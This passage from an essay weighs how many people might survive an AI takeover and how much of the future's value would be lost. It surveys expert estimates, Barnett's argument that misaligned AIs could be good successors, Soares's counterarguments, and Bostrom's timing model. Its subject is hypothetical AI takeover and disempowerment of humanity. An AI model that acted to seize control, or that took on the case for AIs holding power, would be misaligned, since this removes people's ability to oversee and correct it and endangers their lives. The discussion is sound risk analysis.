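Greenblatt's 25% assumes a takeover happens, while Levin's 29% already includes the probability of one, so the two aren't directly comparable. Shlegeris says he mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow a takeover. Combining Shlegeris's 35% chance of a takeover in the next ten years with Greenblatt's 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in that period. The expected share of humanity killed is about 18%. The participant who replied to Christiano thinks many people would live reasonable lives in about half of takeovers. His 15–20% also covers catastrophes caused by people misusing AI.

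### Surveys and polls

Expert surveys offer little help because they rarely ask about survival after a takeover. A 2023 survey asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues how good or bad they expected advanced AI to be. But according to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the survey did not separate extinction from disempowerment. A researcher who expected AIs to kill everyone could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected them to run a comfortable world without human control.

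The post's own polls, from December 2025, were an attempt to separate the two outcomes. They covered a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The median estimate among twelve people was a 15% chance that AGI would cause mass loss of life. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%, though the later polls had as few as five responses. When 21 people chose the mildest outcome they would call doom, about 80% of them didn't count disempowerment.

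With so few volunteers, the polls say almost nothing about what experts in general believe. The views of the post's author are clearer. He also gave 15% to mass loss of life, but 60% to disempowerment without it. If every mass loss of life came with a loss of human control, he would expect only one in five losses of control to be deadly:

15% / (15% + 60%) = 20%

But he counts gradual loss of control as disempowerment, and he thinks this would usually be peaceful, so his 20% covers more than takeovers in the sense used here. A sudden seizure of power could be much deadlier.

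*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compared people worried about AI risk with people sceptical of it. The median worried participant gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. The groups disagreed less when they considered the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction or the collapse of civilisation, such as a large fall in well-being or population. So part of their disagreement was about how soon disaster might come and whether it would kill nearly everyone. But these results don't measure how many people either group would expect to survive a takeover.

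### What the numbers rest on

Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, because no AI has ever taken over the world. The estimates combine fairly solid arguments about physics with guesses about the motives of future AIs, the behaviour of distant civilisations and the course of a conflict that may never happen. The arithmetic makes it easier to see which guesses matter but doesn't make them more reliable.

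Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. Christiano says people should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learned anything new. Only his 15% for a takeover by AIs that humans build is related to his job, and he wouldn't recommend deferring to even that one.

Similar estimates from different people may not be independent evidence. The participant who replied to Christiano noticed that many of his own numbers were close to Christiano's, but he thought this mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject. He also assigned a 33% chance to events not fitting any of his categories. Most of these writers know one another's arguments, and many take part in the same online discussions, so they may share mistakes.

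Another approach is to use a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to suggest how often something happens. *AGI catastrophe and takeover* does this. Its author lowered his probability of extinction as a result, though he came to think AI was more important than he had before. His final probabilities were higher than those he got from the reference classes alone. He had to judge how closely past events resemble the arrival of AGI, much as Greenblatt and his critics had to judge how closely a takeover would resemble a coup.

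Some participants concluded that nobody knows enough to give a number. That is a reasonable reaction to a figure such as 25%, which could easily have been 15% or 40%. But judgement is still needed, because saying that a takeover would certainly kill everyone, or that people would probably be fine, is also an estimate. Someone who is nearly certain that everyone would die has to be confident that the AI would have no sufficient motive to spare anyone, or that something would almost always override that motive. Near-certainty that most people would live requires confidence both that the AI would choose to spare them and that it could take power without killing them. There is no good evidence for either conclusion.

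## If people survive, how much of the future's value is still lost?

Even an AI that spared everyone on Earth would keep nearly all the other resources in the reachable universe. Longtermists think the most important effects of what people do now are those on the far future, so they care most about who decides how those resources are used. Their short reply to the hope that an AI would spare humanity is that people living on one planet would have almost no say in that decision.

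Soares allowed that some people might survive, but he hadn't tried hard to work out what would happen to them because he thinks it "doesn't much matter relative to the issue of securing the cosmic endowment". Christiano thinks survival is far more likely than Soares does, but he agrees that the death toll isn't a big factor in how much he cares about AI risk, partly because he wants humanity to build an excellent civilisation as well as stay alive.

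### How little survival adds

The reply assumes linear value, meaning that putting twice the resources to good use is twice as valuable, without limit. People can reject the reply if they think that value has an upper limit, or that the only effects that matter are those on people who will exist anyway.

Let the whole endowment be worth 1 if humanity keeps control and uses it well. After a takeover, survivors hold a share *s*, which they also use well, and the AI holds the rest. Let *a* be the value of what the AI does with a resource, compared with good use of the same resource. If the AI makes paperclips that nobody enjoys, *a* is 0. If its civilisation is as good as ours could have been, *a* is 1. The loss from the takeover is then:

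1 − [*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*] = (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)

If everyone dies, *s* is 0 and the loss is 1 − *a*. Survival therefore reduces the loss by *s*(1 − *a*), which is at most *s* unless the AI's use of resources is worse than nothing.

If survivors keep one star out of 10²², *s* is 10⁻²². Some writers count only about 4 billion reachable galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, *s* would be 2.5 × 10⁻²¹. An AI might let people have a billionth of everything, but the table shows that this would hardly change the loss.

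| Value of the AI's use of a resource (*a*) | Loss if everyone dies | Loss if survivors hold a billionth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0999999999 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.74999999925 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.999999999 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4999999985 |

A tiny share could still be an enormous amount. A trillionth of 10²² stars is ten billion stars, more than one for each person alive, and even on the smaller count of galaxies it is 400 million. One participant in the discussion with Soares pointed out that survivors with a small share needn't be confined to the Solar System or limited to primitive technology, since the AI could avoid imposing either restriction while giving up little. Such people might live better than anyone in history. Someone who accepts linear value can agree with all of this and still think the takeover was a disaster, because the AI has the rest.

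The hope of survival and the longtermist reply both depend on how small a share of the AI's potential resources people need. Because that share is so small, the AI could spare people while giving up little, but if value scales linearly with resources, their survival also adds little to the future's total value. If the endowment were a thousand times smaller, a given gift to humanity would be a thousand times larger as a share of both the AI's resources and the future's value. So a stronger argument that the AI would give up little by sparing Earth also strengthens the case that survivors would keep almost none of the future's value.

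The answer now depends almost entirely on *a*, which depends on what a misaligned AI would do with the universe, not on how large the universe is.

### Could a misaligned AI be a good successor?

Christiano once guessed that this was the highest-impact question in moral philosophy. A future run by AI could be good because the AI does what people want, or because the AI gets what it wants and that happens to be worth having. He spends most of his time on the first possibility. When pressed for a number, he guessed that the second would recover 25% of the expected value that humanity loses by building a misaligned AI, though he thought further reflection could move the figure to anywhere from 0% to more than 90%. On his guess, *a* is about 0.25 and the loss is about 75%, whether or not anyone survives. The expected loss is the same whether every AI civilisation is a quarter as good as ours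 or one in four is just as good and the others are worthless.

He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction leaves an empty universe worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must have an *a* of at least 0.9.

Many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks they are comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. The universe might contain an automated PepsiCo that spreads from star to star, maximising a goal that began as profit, rather than strange new minds making art. He also distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether its goals are good. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still want to fill the universe with things of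 no value. He worries that people will confuse the two questions, especially if developers train AIs to seem sympathetic.

Still, he thinks some misaligned AIs would be good successors. In his deliberately strange example, we simulate Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than our own, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap planets, which seems better than each taking a 10% chance of extinction. The simulators could first check that the simulated people would do the same for others, to keep selfish civilisations from exploiting the scheme.

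Christiano considers this a hopeless way to build an AI. The example shows that a successor need not share our goals in detail, but its simulated people come from much the same process that produced us, so it is poor evidence about a system that was trained to predict text and complete tasks and then took over the world. Even if we could build a successor that was probably good, Christiano would prefer an aligned AI, because humanity could then take longer to think and hand over control later if that still seemed right.

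One reader told Christiano that paperclip maximisers are "not really that bad", since humanity would at least have left a permanent mark on the universe. He replied that this is a matter of degree. If a universe of paperclips were halfway between extinction and flourishing, avoiding it would be nearly as important as avoiding extinction. In the formula, *a* would be 0.5, and half of the future's value would be lost.

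### Barnett's case against favouring human values

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded an AI startup, is much more optimistic about *a*. His *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) considers total utilitarianism, on which the best future is the one with the most happiness, or the most satisfied preferences, no matter who has them. AIs that run the world will probably satisfy their own preferences whether or not they are aligned. Barnett therefore thinks a utilitarian has no obvious reason to care whether those preferences match ours. Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, a misaligned AI would leave a civilisation behind.

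Barnett considers two reasons why the aligned future might still contain more happiness. The first is that misaligned AIs might not be conscious. He answers that aligned and misaligned AIs would learn from much the same human data. Consciousness also seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so it probably isn't a rare accident. And an AI with an odd goal might still feel real satisfaction, taking as much delight in a paperclip as a person can take in a luxury watch.

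The second reason is that some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings, and aligned AIs would help them do it. Barnett thinks few humans want this. Apart from having children, people create conscious beings mostly to eat them. Most people also want to leave wild habitats alone, while an AI that didn't care about nature could cover them with datacentres full of happy minds. He expects aligned AIs to work mostly on making the people alive at the time richer. A small population of very rich humans might have less total happiness than a vast population of poorer AIs. On his view, *a* could be close to 1 or even above it.

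Barnett has a good point about the standard of comparison. In the formula above, humanity uses the endowment well if it keeps control, and it might not. If humanity would really have got a value of *h* from each resource, the loss from a takeover is:

(1 − *s*)(*h* − *a*)

If *h* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.1, a takeover loses only a tenth of what was possible, but half of what humanity would have achieved. If *a* is greater than *h*, the takeover is a gain. But *s* still matters as little as before, so human survival has no more weight in Barnett's argument than in the longtermist reply. The stakes are lower in Barnett's argument because the AI's civilisation is worth more.

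### How different are human and AI values?

In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one participant objected that nearly all the value in a rich future would come from beings deliberately trying to create it. He argued that the happiness of AIs that happened to be conscious while they made microchips would be negligible by comparison. He thought that even two agents who both wanted to create good experiences could disagree so much about which are best that each would consider the other's use of computing power at most a hundredth as valuable as its own.

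He also thought a minority of altruists could achieve a lot. Suppose 10% of resources belong to people who have reflected carefully and want to create as many good lives as possible, while everyone else competes for status. The status seekers might spend their wealth on rare things, such as land on Earth, and sell their computing power cheaply to the altruists. Most of the computing power would then go towards creating good lives.

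Barnett replied that selfish happiness counts as much as any other kind, so an AI that gives itself intense pleasure creates value even if it doesn't intend to benefit anyone else. The participant answered that selfish agents have no reason to create many more happy beings, so there would be few of them relative to the resources available. He accepted that this is also true of selfish humans.

In another participant's toy model, a million sets of values are compatible with humanity's broad moral concepts. Humans hold a thousand of these sets, including utilitarianism, in equal measure, so an aligned AI gives utilitarianism a weight of one in a thousand. A misaligned AI's values are a random draw from the same million, which gives utilitarianism an expected weight of one in a million. A utilitarian should therefore expect a thousand times as much value from the aligned AI.

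That result depends on the assumption that resources spent on any other values are worthless to a utilitarian. Suppose instead that they are worth a fraction *e* of what a utilitarian would have got from them. The value of the misaligned future compared with the aligned one is then approximately:

*a* / *h* ≈ (10⁻⁶ + *e*) / (10⁻³ + *e*)

If *e* is 0, the ratio is a thousandth, as in the original model. If *e* is one in 10,000, the ratio is 0.09. If *e* is 1%, which corresponds to the first objection's "100 times less valuable", the ratio is 0.91 and the takeover loses only about 9% of the value. So large differences in values are not enough to make the misaligned future much worse, because humans' values also differ from one another.

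The aligned future is clearly better only if humans would come to agree more with one another than with the AI. The first participant expects this because he thinks morally thoughtful humans would converge on views like his after long reflection, while AIs would not, because training gives them messed-up and very specific values. If such reflection led humans to put 10% of the aligned future's resources toward utilitarian aims instead of 0.1%, and *e* stayed at 1%, the ratio would fall from 0.91 to 0.09.

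Barnett doubts that human values are so dependable, because nobody knows what the next few generations will value either, and utilitarianism barely existed as a movement 500 years ago. The participant with the toy model agreed that he would worry about descendants who believed they had a duty to enslave their enemies. But he shares much more background with future humans than with an AI, so he expects their values to be closer to his.

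Barnett's optimism also covers a different group of AIs from *a*, which here describes only AIs that have taken over. He expects most misaligned AIs to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, and they would probably have more reason to respect others than an AI that took over by force. AIs that take over probably have worse values than the average misaligned AI, because an AI that respected people's wishes would be less likely to seize power.

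### A universe with nobody in it

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares denies the occasional accusation that he values only human life. He says he would count a future full of strange artificial minds having their own kind of fun as a win. He objects to misaligned AI because he expects it to lead to a future without fun of any kind.

He illustrates this with a text-predicting AI that becomes superintelligent, burns the biosphere and takes apart one star after another for energy to put on puppet shows. In these shows, vaguely human shapes perform endless dances, which satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. The shows are complex, and no two puppets speak the same words. But no one is watching, because the AI never had feelings and has long since taken itself apart to make room for more shows. *a* is still 0 even though the AI had complicated goals learned from human data,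 so Soares argues that such goals don't guarantee that an AI will create something worthwhile.

How likely this is depends partly on how common consciousness would be among AIs. Soares has said he is about 90% confident that if we produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. He suspects that consciousness came from an accidental shortcut in human evolution. He argues that a powerful system doesn't need consciousness, using the example of a time machine that produces random actions and resets the universe until it is full of paperclips. To someone inside that universe, events would seem brilliantly planned to produce paperclips, though no mind had planned them.

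The time machine shows that a process can achieve difficult goals without experience, but nobody can build one. The AIs that people do build may need to model themselves and their surroundings much as animals do. Barnett's octopuses are some evidence that such abilities come with consciousness, although octopuses and humans both evolved in bodies they had to keep alive. We don't yet have a good way to choose between these views, and Soares's 90% seems too confident. But consciousness alone would not make *a* large, because a conscious AI could still use nearly all its resources on things that nobody experiences.

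Soares also answers the charge that favouring human values is speciesist. In another of his stories, humans meet a sentient alien ant queen who would kill them all for their resources. When they ask whether sentient beings naturally respect one another, her drones reply, "that's a you thing". Concern for all minds, however alien, is a value that some humans hold. Someone who wants that concern to shape the future has a reason to keep control away from an AI that lacks it, even if they don't think human bodies or pleasures are special.

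This is a good reply to the claim that impartial people should be indifferent to who wins, but it doesn't settle how often an AI trained on human writing would share such concern. Soares thinks even randomly chosen aliens would do much better than a misaligned AI, because evolution and life in societies have shaped their values as they shaped ours. Barnett thinks training on human data would have much of the same effect on an AI's values. Someone who assigns a 60% probability to *a* = 0, 30% to *a* = 0.25 and 10% to *a* = 1 would have an expected *a* of 0.175, which is an expected loss of 82.5%.

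### Futures worse than empty

An AI's civilisation could also contain more suffering than happiness, which would make *a* negative. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay argued that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and may be the simplest way to do so. An AI that built huge numbers of robots or software workers might therefore give them something like pain if that made them more efficient. If the AI were indifferent to suffering, it would have no reason to look for a gentler design. Few of these workers might suffer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, but vast numbers could if simple programs can suffer.

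The AI might also destroy civilisations that would otherwise have flourished. Soares's puppet-show AI takes apart the stars of young alien species along with our own. If such species exist within reach, a nuclear war that ended humanity might leave the universe to them, while an expanding AI would not. The AI's *a* would then be negative compared with leaving the stars alone, even if it never created a suffering mind.

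Soares thinks futures worse than an empty universe are fairly rare, and gives almost no probability to one about as bad as physically possible. But even a small chance of a very bad future can offset a lot of good. If there is a 10% chance that *a* is −1 and a 90% chance that it is 0.1, the average is −0.01, so the expected loss is 101%.

Survivors might suffer too. One commenter thought an AI that cared about preserving the human species, but about no other human value, could be much worse than extinction in a nuclear war. Another replied that keeping people unconscious in containers would take the fewest resources. If value scales linearly, the misery of only eight billion captives would matter as little to the total as their happiness would. Their misery would matter far more if the AI wanted as many preserved humans as possible, because it would fill the endowment with them.

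### Is survival evidence about the AI's values?

Survival might still matter as evidence about the AI's values. One participant in the debate over what "doom" means reasoned that an AI that leaves the Solar System to humans must have decided that this is the best use of those atoms. On this view, its values can't be wholly alien, so it will probably do broadly good things with the rest of the universe too.

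The inference is weak if people survive because the AI is slightly kind. It could give a billionth of its resources to existing people and use the rest for paperclips, which would leave *a* at 0. Its kindness might also extend to any weaker beings it met in space. If it left them 1% of the endowment and they used it well, *a* would be 0.01 and the loss 99%. For the loss to be much smaller, the AI would need to want large numbers of good lives to exist, in addition to not wanting to kill existing beings. If its values were humanlike enough that it spent 30% of its resources on good lives, *a* would be 0.3 and the loss 70%.

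How much survival should raise our estimate of *a* depends on which AIs would spare people. Suppose half of the AIs that might take over are humanlike, with an *a* of 0.3, and half are alien, with an *a* of 0. The humanlike ones always spare people. The alien ones never do so out of kindness, but some might as part of a trade with distant civilisations.

| Which AIs spare people | Chance that the AI is humanlike if people survive | Expected loss if people survive |
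|---|---|---|
| Only humanlike ones | 100% | 70% |
| Humanlike ones and three quarters of alien ones | 57% | 83% |
| All of them | 50% | 85% |

In the first row, survival is very good news because it proves that the AI is humanlike. In the last row, survival is no evidence about the AI's values, since an AI that spares people for payment may still have no goal except making paperclips.

But the expected loss before anyone knows the outcome is 85% in all three rows. In the first row, for example, half of takeovers lose 70% and the other half, in which everyone dies, lose 100%. So an argument made today that people would probably survive lowers the expected loss only if it gives us reason to think that humanlike AIs are more common than we had assumed. Christiano's point that AIs learn from humans may give us some reason to think so, but an argument about acausal trade gives us none.

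If value is linear in the number of good lives, trading for survival can even make things worse. Matolcsi proposes that successful civilisations give an AI ten planets for sparing one. If the AI uses the ten for paperclips, they are wasted. Someone who cares about the particular people on the spared planet could reasonably accept that trade, but someone who only wanted as many good lives as possible would keep the ten.

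Some resemblance to human values could also be dangerous. Soares notes that agents who share some of our concerns are more likely to produce both the best outcomes and the worst, because they care about the things that matter to us. An AI obsessed with human experiences might create wonderful or terrible ones, while one obsessed with paperclips would create neither. Survival can therefore be evidence that *a* has a wider range without being strong evidence that its average is high.

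### What if humanity would never have had the stars?

All these losses are relative to a vast future that humanity might never have reached. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high should not expect such a future, because the danger may continue after this century.

In the simplest version of his model, each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of ending everything. The expected value of the future is:

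*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …] = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

If *r* is one in six, which is Ord's figure for the next century, the future is worth five centuries. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk raises that to six. The gain is one century however small *r* is. With a risk of one in a thousand, the value rises from 999 centuries to 1,000.

The gain is larger if later centuries are worth more. A civilisation expanding in all directions at a steady speed fills a volume that grows with the cube of time. If each century's value grew in the same way and *r* were still one in six, removing this century's risk would be worth about 1,100 times the value of the first century, which is large but far below the figure of 10²² star systems.

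The usual answer is that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, and that risk will become very small if people get through it. If the risk fell to one in a million per century, humanity could expect about a million more centuries, and surviving this one would be extremely valuable. Soares thinks no natural disaster could kill everyone once people had spread a little way into space. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect such a large and lasting fall in risk.

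If persistent risk meant that humans in control could expect only five more centuries, people whom a powerful AI protected for a million years might be better off. But if an AI could protect people for that long, then a civilisation can become stable, and an equally capable aligned AI could presumably stabilise one that humans control. It is therefore hard to believe both that a misaligned AI would securely hold the cosmic endowment and that humanity with an equally capable aligned AI would soon perish.

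Some participants in the discussion of "doom" doubted that humanity would expand into space. They suggested that debris in orbit might block the way, that settling other stars might never be worth the resources, or that humanity might prefer to use those resources for something else. Aliens may also have claimed much of the universe. Soares expects an Earth-based civilisation to control a region with a radius of roughly 250 million light years before it reaches the borders of others. That region is about 3.5 millionths of the volume of Ord's affectable universe.

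The following table shows the survivors' share of resources, measured by energy, if they keep Earth and the sunlight that falls on it. The figures assume that stars are spread evenly.

| What humanity would otherwise have used | Survivors' share (*s*) |
|---|---|
| The whole endowment, 10²² stars | 4.5 × 10⁻³² |
| A region of 250 million light years, about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ stars | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| The Sun's full output | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
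| Earth alone | 1 |

If value is linear, whether humanity would have reached other galaxies hardly matters. If *a* is 0, survivors confined to Earth have lost nearly everything even if humanity would otherwise have used only the Sun. They keep a large share of the value only if humanity would never have used much beyond Earth. Uncertainty about how much humanity would have obtained doesn't change this conclusion, because a 1% chance of the full endowment is worth as much, in expectation, as 10²⁰ stars for certain. A 1% chance is also large enough to avoid the objection that very small chances of enormous gains shouldn't dominate every decision.

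The resources needed for expansion also matter for the AI. If it couldn't reach other stars either, sparing Earth would no longer take a negligible share of its resources. If it had to rely on solar panels like those Peters describes, keeping Earth habitable would mean losing most of the Sun's power, with no other stars to make up for the loss. Shelters would still take very little, but an AI confined to one star would need to care much more about humanity to leave the whole planet alone.

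## On which moral views does survival lower the stakes?

If value grows in proportion to resources, human survival after an AI takeover hardly reduces the loss, because the survivors would hold so little of the cosmic endowment. Survival matters much more if value levels off as resources grow, or if the only people who matter morally are those who exist now or will exist whatever we do.

### When a modest future is nearly the best one

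*Beyond Existential Risk*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere if they prefer, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. On a common-sense view, this future seems to have at least a large part of the value of the best possible one.

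Common-sense utopia would also take very few resources. Humanity now uses about 2.4 kilowatts per person, counting the energy lost in power stations and engines. At that rate, a hundred billion people would need 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, which is about 0.14% of the sunlight that falls on Earth. So an AI that left Earth alone would leave people enough energy for common-sense utopia. On moral views where such a future is close to the best possible, little value would be lost in a takeover that ended this way, even though the AI kept all the other stars.

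Survival lowers the stakes only if value levels off very quickly as more resources are put to good use. Suppose a future's value is proportional to some power of *s*, the share of the endowment put to good use, and that whatever the AI does with the rest is worth nothing.

| Power | Value of a billionth of the endowment | Value of one star out of 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear value) | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻²² |
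| 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.006 |

If value is proportional to resources raised to the power 0.1, ten times the resources add only 26% to the value, but survivors with a billionth of the endowment still lose 87% of the value. On Christiano's figures for the chances of takeover and death, the expected loss would be 20.6, compared with 22 if every takeover killed most people. For survivors to keep half the value, the power would have to be about 1/30, and ten times the resources would then add only 8%.

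A power function keeps rising slowly for ever. A bounded view instead sets a limit that no future can exceed. MacAskill and Assadi's example is bounded total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being and puts the total through a function that flattens out, such as the hyperbolic tangent:

*V* = tanh(*x*)

Let *x* be total well-being divided by the total in common-sense utopia. Common-sense utopia then has a value of tanh(1), or 76% of the maximum. Ten billion people with equally long and happy lives would have an *x* of 0.1 and only 10% of the maximum value. If the curve flattened out at a tenth of that scale, the same ten billion people would reach 76% of the maximum. How bad a takeover would be on this view therefore depends on where the limit lies, and common sense doesn't determine whether it is nearer to ten billion happy people or a trillion.

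### Is there an upper limit?

MacAskill and Assadi support the intuition with a gamble. Suppose we could choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. They think that, intuitively, no future is good enough to justify the gamble. But refusing it only commits us to thinking that common-sense utopia is at least a thousandth as valuable as the best future. Someone who thinks it is half as valuable must also refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of the best future. Many people probably would, though it is hard to know whether they have really imagined what they would be turning down.

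A bounded view also avoids some paradoxes about tiny probabilities. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ units of value if this takes *n* tosses. Each possible *n* adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 unit to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. Someone with linear value should therefore give up anything they own for a chance to play. They should also accept huge losses for a tiny chance of a large enough gain, which philosophers call fanaticism. If value has a limit, no prize can make up for an arbitrarily small probability.

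But MacAskill and Assadi reject the argument that, because value is bounded, futures are either nearly perfect or nearly worthless. One of their objections is that the limit on value would have to fall within a narrow range. If it is too high, most good futures fall far short of it. If it is so low that the world is already close to it, protecting the future can add little.

MacAskill and Assadi also object that, on a bounded view, what we should do today depends on how well people lived in ancient societies or how well aliens live now, because those lives use up part of the limited total. That seems absurd, and it could also remove the special importance of survival. If there are vast numbers of aliens, anything that happens here changes the total only slightly, and over such a small range the curve of value is almost a straight line. They conclude that someone with a bounded view may in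 practice have to act much like someone with a linear view.

Whether this happens depends on the curve. Suppose survivors' total well-being is 1 and the full endowment could support a billion times as much. With the curve *x*/(1 + *x*) and no aliens, survivors keep half the value. If aliens already have a total of 10¹², survivors keep only about a billionth of the value humanity could have added, the same as with linear value. Aliens make little difference with tanh, the curve MacAskill and Assadi use as their example, because it approaches its limit so quickly. Survivors keep 76% of the value without aliens and 86% with them, however many there are. So the objection works against some bounded views but not against their example.

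Their argument about suffering is harder to answer. They imagine a future in which all the Solar System's resources support beings who live very long lives in agony. Someone could try to end the suffering with a technology that might instead make it ten times larger. It seems plausible that they should take the risk only if the chance of increasing the suffering is below about 10%, which implies that ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad. If so, there would be no limit to how bad a future could be, even if there were a limit to how good it could be.

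This matters for takeover because the AI would control nearly everything. If one happy solar system is close to the upper limit of value, and suffering counts in full, an AI could cancel out the value of the survivors' lives by filling one of its 10²² star systems with equally intense suffering. A small good society is therefore close to the best outcome only if nobody else creates much that is bad. The same reasoning has a consequence few people would accept. If there is more than a minuscule chance that the cosmos ends up full of suffering, the survival of civilisation has negative expected value even without a takeover, and promoting extinction might be best.

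The view that value is bounded remains a reasonable position for someone who dislikes fanaticism. But on that view, human survival preserves most of the value only if the limit is low, the AI creates very little suffering, and people's lives are good.

### Counting the people alive now

On a person-affecting view, a takeover is bad because of what it does to people who exist or will exist anyway. The unused galaxies don't count, nor do the happy people who might have lived there. The simplest calculation multiplies the world's population by the probability of takeover and the expected share of people killed. With 8.2 billion people and a 10% chance of takeover, the results are:

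| Expected share killed in a takeover | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 25% | 205 million |
| 50% (Greenblatt's estimate) | 410 million |
| 90% | 738 million |

If a takeover kills 25% of people rather than 90%, the stakes fall by a factor of 3.6. That is a large difference, but even the lowest figure for expected deaths is more than the number of people who die from all causes in three years at today's rate. Disagreement about the chance of takeover can easily matter as much. A 35% chance of a takeover that kills 25% of people gives 718 million expected deaths, almost the same as a 10% chance of one that kills 90%.

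This calculation leaves out what people alive now could gain from superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, since everyone alive is going to die of something. He assumes that people have 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With an aligned one, their risk of death might stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

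(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97%. Bostrom adds in a footnote that *x* can also stand for the expected fraction of people killed. Since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, he suggests that the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could be 100%.

But the model has no separate term for the lives of people who survive a takeover. We can add one. Let *t* be the probability of takeover, *k* the share of people it kills, *A* the years an aligned AI would give each person and *L* the years each survivor would have, both adjusted for quality. If *B* is what people can expect without superintelligence, launching it benefits them on average when:

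(1 − *t*)*A* + *t*(1 − *k*)*L* > *B*

The table shows the highest *t* that meets this condition, assuming that a year under an aligned AI is as good as a year now. The last column discounts future years at 3% a year, one of the rates Bostrom uses. This discounting reduces 40 years to 18 and 1,400 years to 33.

| What happens after a takeover | Highest acceptable *t*, no discounting | Highest acceptable *t*, 3% discounting |
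|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 97% | 44% |
| Half die, and the rest live out ordinary lives | 99% | 61% |
| Half die, and the rest get the same long lives as under an aligned AI | 100% | 88% |
| Half die, and the rest live as long, but each year is as bad as a year now is good | 65% | 29% |

Bostrom's 100% requires survivors to share in the benefits. Survival hardly changes the result without discounting, because the prospect of such a long life makes almost any chance of death acceptable, but it matters a great deal with discounting. In the table, 1,400 years are also worth 35 times as much as 40, although few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom allows for this reluctance by raising total years to a power, typically 0.74, which on its own lowers the 97% to about 93%.

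Survival makes more difference to when superintelligence should arrive. In his timing model, Bostrom weighs the deaths that occur during a delay against the progress that safety research makes. Suppose a launch now has a 50% chance of ending in takeover, and research lowers that chance by 5% of its current level each year. If a takeover would kill everyone, the best delay under his formula, without discounting, is about nine years. If half would die and the rest would live for 1,400 years, it is best to launch at once. But if half would die and the survivors would only live out ordinary lives, the best delay is still eight and a half years. So on a person-affecting view, what the survivors' lives are like can matter more than how many people survive.

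In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing towards superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom says that his models don't support any particular policy on their own. In those models, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years once superintelligence is nearly ready, when researchers could test the actual system.

A critic of Bostrom's paper raised a different problem by comparing a 97% chance that everyone dies with a certainty that 97% of people die, where the survivors live for 1,400 years in both cases. Bostrom's basic model rates these equally, but most people would find it horrifying to kill 97% of humanity to benefit the rest. And anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first option is worse, because it will probably leave nobody to have children. One reply was that deliberately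 killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results are the same. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't address the point about future generations. A strict person-affecting view gives extinction no weight beyond the deaths it involves, which is one reason many people don't hold it.

### What kind of life would survivors have?

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers it likely that people will survive and be able to live as well as modest resources allow. They could be healthy for centuries and richer than anyone is today. Many people imagine this kind of small utopia when they hear that an AI might be slightly kind.

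Survivors might also live in a kind of zoo, where the AI feeds and protects them but decides where they live, how many children they have and what they may learn. Or it might alter their minds so that they want only what it provides. Redwood Research counts some such changes as death. Even someone who disagrees may doubt that the altered people's contentment would benefit the people they used to be.

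The AI's reason for sparing people would probably affect which of these lives they got. An AI that cared about what existing people want would have reason to let them run their own lives. If it spared them in exchange for payment, their treatment would depend on what the buyers asked for. An AI that valued *Homo sapiens* as a rare species might be satisfied with a breeding population. All three motives could produce the same death toll, so we can infer little about how survivors would live from an estimate of survival.

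Some survivors might be worse off than the dead. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one participant asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to protecting weak agents' preferences couldn't devote another trillionth to watching its enemies suffer, or to exercising arbitrary power over others. He thought that, from a purely selfish point of view, he might prefer that a misaligned AI kill everyone. He also worried that talk of kindness would lead people to picture a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a small utopia, which might not seem so bad to someone who expects to die of old age anyway.

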